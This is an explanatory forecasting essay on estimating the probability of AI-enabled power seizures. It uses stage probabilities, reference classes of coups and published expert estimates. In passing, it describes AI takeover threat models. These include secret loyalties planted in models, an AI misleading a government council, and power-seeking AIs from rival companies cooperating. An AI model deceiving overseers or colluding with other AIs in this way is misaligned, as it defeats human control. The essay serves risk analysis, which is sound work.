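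Almost all of the 25% forecast comes from the case in which AI is very strong. If that case had a 10% chance, the forecast would be 9%, and if it had a 50% chance, the forecast would be 40%. The nearest published figure for that chance comes from an expert panel described in *Introducing LEAP*. The average expert expected 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that AI progress had been closest to a "rapid" scenario. This figure predicts the panel's opinions rather than giving a probability of rapid progress, and the organisers reworded their report after critics pointed this out. A forecaster who still used 23% as the chance of very strong AI would get a forecast of 19%.

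There are good reasons to expect a hidden cause of this kind. A reader commenting on *The bullseye framework*, a forum essay arguing against AI doom, expects improvements to be "highly correlated in general-purpose AIs", since GPT-4 was better than GPT-3 at almost everything. Weak AI would also make the later stages harder. Davidson thinks today's drones might be enough to start a coup, but that the army could then retake control unless the president or some other source of legitimacy held it back.

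Fast progress could also weaken rivals. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that fear of war and unemployment might distract the elites who could otherwise block a seizure. They might also struggle to tell a bid for permanent power from ordinary corruption. Capital owners could become so rich that they had little wish to object.

But assuming a 95% chance at every stage is unrealistic, because AI in 2026 is much better at proofs than at office work, and rivals can use strong AI too. If rivals failed 60% of the time no matter how strong AI became, the forecast would be 16% instead of 25%.

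Treating the stages as independent can also make the estimate too high if leaders are more likely to attempt a self-coup when insiders are less likely to obey. Suppose a secure leader has a 2% chance of trying and insiders would obey him 80% of the time, while a desperate leader has a 20% chance of trying but insiders would obey him only 20% of the time. If half of leaders are desperate, the average chances of an attempt and of obedience are 11% and 50%, which multiply to 5.5%. The true chance of an attempt that insiders obey is 2.8%. Yoon, who acted with little support, looks more like the desperate leader.

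How much very strong AI matters also depends on who is plotting. Hadshar thinks a company could secretly build a robot army only after a dramatic acceleration in AI progress, but a head of state could get personally loyal machines without one. If forecasters put the company route at 5% and the head-of-state route at 8%, the chance of at least one happening is between 8% and 13%, depending on how likely both are to happen together.

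### Repeated attempts and delays

Small yearly risks add up. Suppose there is a 5% chance of an attempt each year and each attempt has a 50% chance of success. The yearly risk is 2.5%, and the risk over ten years is:

1 − 0.975¹⁰ = 0.22, or 22%

This assumes that one attempt's success is unrelated to the next. The 50% might instead reflect doubt about something lasting, such as whether the army's machines would obey an unlawful order. Then either every attempt would succeed or none would, and the ten-year risk would be half of the 40% chance that anyone tries, or 20%. The difference is small because two attempts in the same decade are unlikely. With a 30% yearly chance of an attempt, the ten-year risk would be 80% if attempts succeed or fail independently, and 49% if they all depend on the same lasting factor.

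The yearly risk may also change over time. In the Future of Life Institute's *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)* (2025), Davidson expected the danger to emerge and be settled within about four years, without an election in between. He thought later coups would become almost impossible if AI systems throughout the government then refused to help anyone take power illegitimately. If so, a forecaster who spread the risk evenly over 30 years would underestimate it in the dangerous years and overestimate it afterwards.

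A delay lowers only a forecast that has a deadline. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a seizure, spread evenly over the ten years from 2027 to 2036, and friction delays every plot by three years without stopping any.

| Forecast | No delay | Three-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2031 | 10% | 4% |
| By the end of 2036 | 20% | 14% |
| No end date | 20% | 20% |

Scott Alexander makes the same point about a pause in AI development in *My AI Opinions*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten: "p(doom) calculations don't give points for delay" (p(doom) is the probability of catastrophe). But if new safeguards have a 5% chance each year of ending the plot for good, a three-year delay would lower the 20% forecast, which has no deadline, to about 17%.

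### Stories with many steps

The opposite mistake is to find a story convincing and never multiply the probabilities of its steps. In the 80,000 Hours scenario, Apex first automates AI research in 2029. The US government then merges American AI development into one secret project, Apex gets three of the nine seats on the project's council, and AI companies come to provide most federal tax revenue. All of this has to happen before Apex's AI can mislead the council and the public.

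80,000 Hours calls this scenario "very stylised" and gives it no probability. A reader who finds every step believable may overestimate the chance of the whole story. Eight necessary steps with an 80% chance each would all happen only 17% of the time, and eight with a 60% chance each less than 2% of the time. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, which concerns catastrophes caused by AI, warns that evidence for one step does not automatically support the whole pathway.

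Alexander asks who would have to take part in a company coup. The chief executive would need help from the people who train the model's values and from security staff who ought to notice unauthorised changes. Alexander compares this to a hospital chief getting doctors to kill his political enemies through deliberate medical errors, and concludes that such conspiracies are rare and difficult. This is a strong objection to scenarios where a secret loyalty is planted in a model at a company staffed like today's. It is weaker if AI has already replaced those employees, but then the forecast has to include the chance that this happens.

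The forecaster should multiply the probabilities of necessary steps only. Apex does not need exactly three seats, since it could control the council's advice in other ways. The forecaster should replace details like this with the broader condition they illustrate, such as one company controlling the information that decision-makers receive. Otherwise the estimate will be too low because it leaves out other ways to reach the same result.

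### Which past cases to start from

Another method starts with how often people have seized power in a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to be informative. These frequencies already reflect friction, so a forecaster should adjust them only for the friction that AI would remove or add.

The broadest modern reference class is all states. Powell and Thyne counted 227 successful coups from 1950 to 2010, when there were about 150 states on average. That is a risk of roughly 2.5% per state per year, or 22% over ten years. Coups have since become rarer, and if half of the four or five attempts a year after 2010 succeeded, the ten-year risk was about 11%.

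80,000 Hours observes that there are "almost never coups in mature democracies" but gives no rate. If a forecaster chooses 25 rich democracies and finds no successful coup in 50 years, the risk is still not zero. A standard correction adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the 1,250 country-years, which gives a risk of about 0.8% per country over ten years.

Neither calculation covers incumbents who gradually remove the limits on their own power. Davidson's main example on AXRP was Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades but which most observers considered authoritarian by 2020. For large democracies, the Forecasting Research Institute survey gives a forecast rather than a historical frequency. Its 25% figure for at least two of eight democracies would mean about 12% for each by 2040, if all eight had the same chance and their outcomes were independent.

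| Reference class | Starting figure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| All states, 1950–2010 | 22% over ten years | Includes many poor countries and dictatorships |
| All states since 2010 | 11% over ten years | Same |
| Rich democracies | 0.8% over ten years | No successes to learn from, and leaves out self-coups |
| Incumbents in large democracies | 12% by 2040 | A forecast that assumes rapid AI progress and covers any cause |

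The wording of a question also matters. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will there be a successful coup d'état in Africa* (2024) lists nine coups in seven countries between 2020 and August 2024, when the question opened. At that rate, the chance of at least one coup within six months was about 62% for the whole continent, but only about 2% for an average African state.

Looking further back would make democracies seem less secure. An 80,000 Hours interview with Davidson includes the remark that over most of history democracy is "more the exception than the rule". But medieval kingdoms are poor evidence about modern courts and elections.

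Some forecasters combine estimates from several reference classes. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) does this for the effects of superhuman AI with a weighted geometric mean, which multiplies the estimates and takes a root. With equal weights, the geometric mean of 11% and 0.8% is 3%, while their ordinary average is 6%. A single estimate of zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Freitas-Groff replaced zeros with the next most extreme value.

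It is better to choose the reference class that fits the plotter than to use such an average. A president of a rich democracy faces the obstacles of a rich democracy, not obstacles halfway between those and a typical state's, so the right class is incumbents in similar countries. No class fits an AI company's chief executive well, so forecasts of a company seizure have to rely mainly on the five stages.

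The class also affects how strong AI would have to be to enable a power seizure. *AI-amplified democratic backsliding*, an index of 27 countries, penalises authoritarian states more than democracies for the same AI capability, because even weak AI may be dangerous where power is already concentrated. The index assumes this, so it suggests which way to adjust a forecast but not by how much.

Past cases are less useful for longer forecasts. Hadshar expects that power grabs may often come late in a long, messy process, and perhaps be carried out by a kind of organisation that does not exist yet.

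### Published estimates

Few people have published a probability for AI-enabled power seizure. In The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, Davidson guessed in July 2025 that the chance in the United States was about 10% within 30 years. He guessed about 2% from existing political trends without AI. If the 10% includes those cases, AI adds about eight percentage points. He would not give a figure for five years, but he could not rule out AI automating AI research within three years, a few people controlling superintelligent AI within four, and a seizure a year later.

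His 10% on AXRP came three weeks later and should not count as a second opinion.

Alexander's estimate covers much more than seizures. If humanity survives the first AIs it can no longer stop, he gives a 30% chance that something else permanently curtails human potential. That could be a partly misaligned AI, a regime with abhorrent values, a biological weapon or a nuclear war. He does not say how much of the 30% comes from dictatorship. He also thinks most people would live well even under a completely secure dictator, so his estimate might exclude some successful coups.

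*David Althaus's Shortform* reports that Stephen Clare put the chance of a much more extreme outcome, a totalitarian regime controlling the world indefinitely, at about 1 in 30,000. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* divides the question into whether such regimes will arise, whether one could dominate the world and whether it could last. *Stable totalitarianism* gives only an upper limit of 1% and calls the calculation highly simplified.

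Three independent steps with a chance of about 3.2% each would give a combined chance of about 1 in 30,000. A hidden cause that made all three steps more likely could easily outweigh a number that small. For example, a 1% chance that AI raises each step to 50% would alone contribute 1 in 800. Althaus also questions how much other countries would resist such a regime, and thinks it considerably more likely that one would control a meaningful share of humanity's future.

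| Estimate | Outcome | Period | How it treats friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson in The Cognitive Revolution: 10% | AI-enabled coup in the United States | 30 years from July 2025 | Overall guess, influenced by weak limits on companies and the president |
| Davidson on AXRP: 10% | Successful AI-enabled coup in the United States | None given, August 2025 | Includes doubts about whether anyone would try and whether it would work |
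| Forecasting Research Institute: about 25% if AI progress is rapid | At least two of eight large democracies become authoritarian, from any cause | By 2040, asked in 2026 | Left to each expert |
| Alexander in Astral Codex Ten: 30% if AI does not eliminate humanity | Human potential permanently curtailed, from several causes | None given | Considers company conspiracies unlikely and expects the public many chances to stop a government |
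| Clare, reported by Althaus: 1 in 30,000 | Totalitarian regime controls the world | Indefinite | Counts on other countries to resist |

Estimates of takeover by AI itself do not belong in this table. Alexander gives a separate 20% chance that the first AIs beyond human control will want to eliminate humanity. Davidson explains that friction affects AI takeover differently. If one chief executive plants a secret loyalty in an AI, that is little reason to think others have done the same. But if one company's training method accidentally produces a power-seeking AI, its competitors' methods may do so too, and the AIs might then cooperate. Having many competing companies therefore protects better against a human plotter than against AI.

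### What should change the forecast

Forecasters will learn little by waiting to see whether a seizure happens. The chance of five years without one is 88% if the yearly risk is 2.5% and 98% if it is 0.5%. They need to watch for changes in the individual stages instead. Many of the observations below come from Davidson's list of warning signs. A larger discount means a lower forecast.

| Observation | Stage most affected | Discount |
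|---|---|---|
| AI agents can reliably do a day's real office work by 2028 instead of the early 2030s | Capability, and most later stages | Smaller |
| One developer's lead grows from months to more than a year, or it keeps its best models to itself | Failure of rivals | Smaller for a company |
| Opposition parties, legislators and courts get access to the strongest AI | Failure of rivals | Larger |
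| An army puts machines that can detain people under one commander | Compliance | Smaller for a head of state |
| Outside testers confirm that military AI refuses unlawful orders, even when someone splits them into small tasks | Compliance | Larger |
| Legislators and judges can see how companies and officials use AI to design weapons | Attempt and failure of rivals | Larger |
| Elections, press freedom or civil society weaken while surveillance grows | Failure of rivals and of the public | Smaller |
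| AI companies provide most government revenue | Failure of the public | Smaller |

Evidence that AI is becoming very strong should change a forecast more than evidence about a single stage. In the invented example, suppose a forecaster sees evidence that would be three times as likely if AI were very strong as if it were not. The chance of very strong AI rises from 30% to 56%, which raises the forecast from 25% to 44%. A safeguard that halved the chance of compliance at every level of AI strength would lower the forecast from 25% to 12%.

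A failed attempt should lower the estimate of how often attempts succeed but raise the estimate of how often people make them. The forecaster also has to check whether the government gained power by defeating the plotters, as Turkey's president did after the failed coup of 2016.

Audits for secret loyalties make a company coup harder, but they can also make it easier for a head of state to seize power. Hadshar points out that a well-meaning company might have hidden a loyalty in military AI so that it could switch the machines off if a government abused them. An audit that removed this loyalty would justify a larger discount on the forecast for a company coup and a smaller one for a seizure by the head of state.
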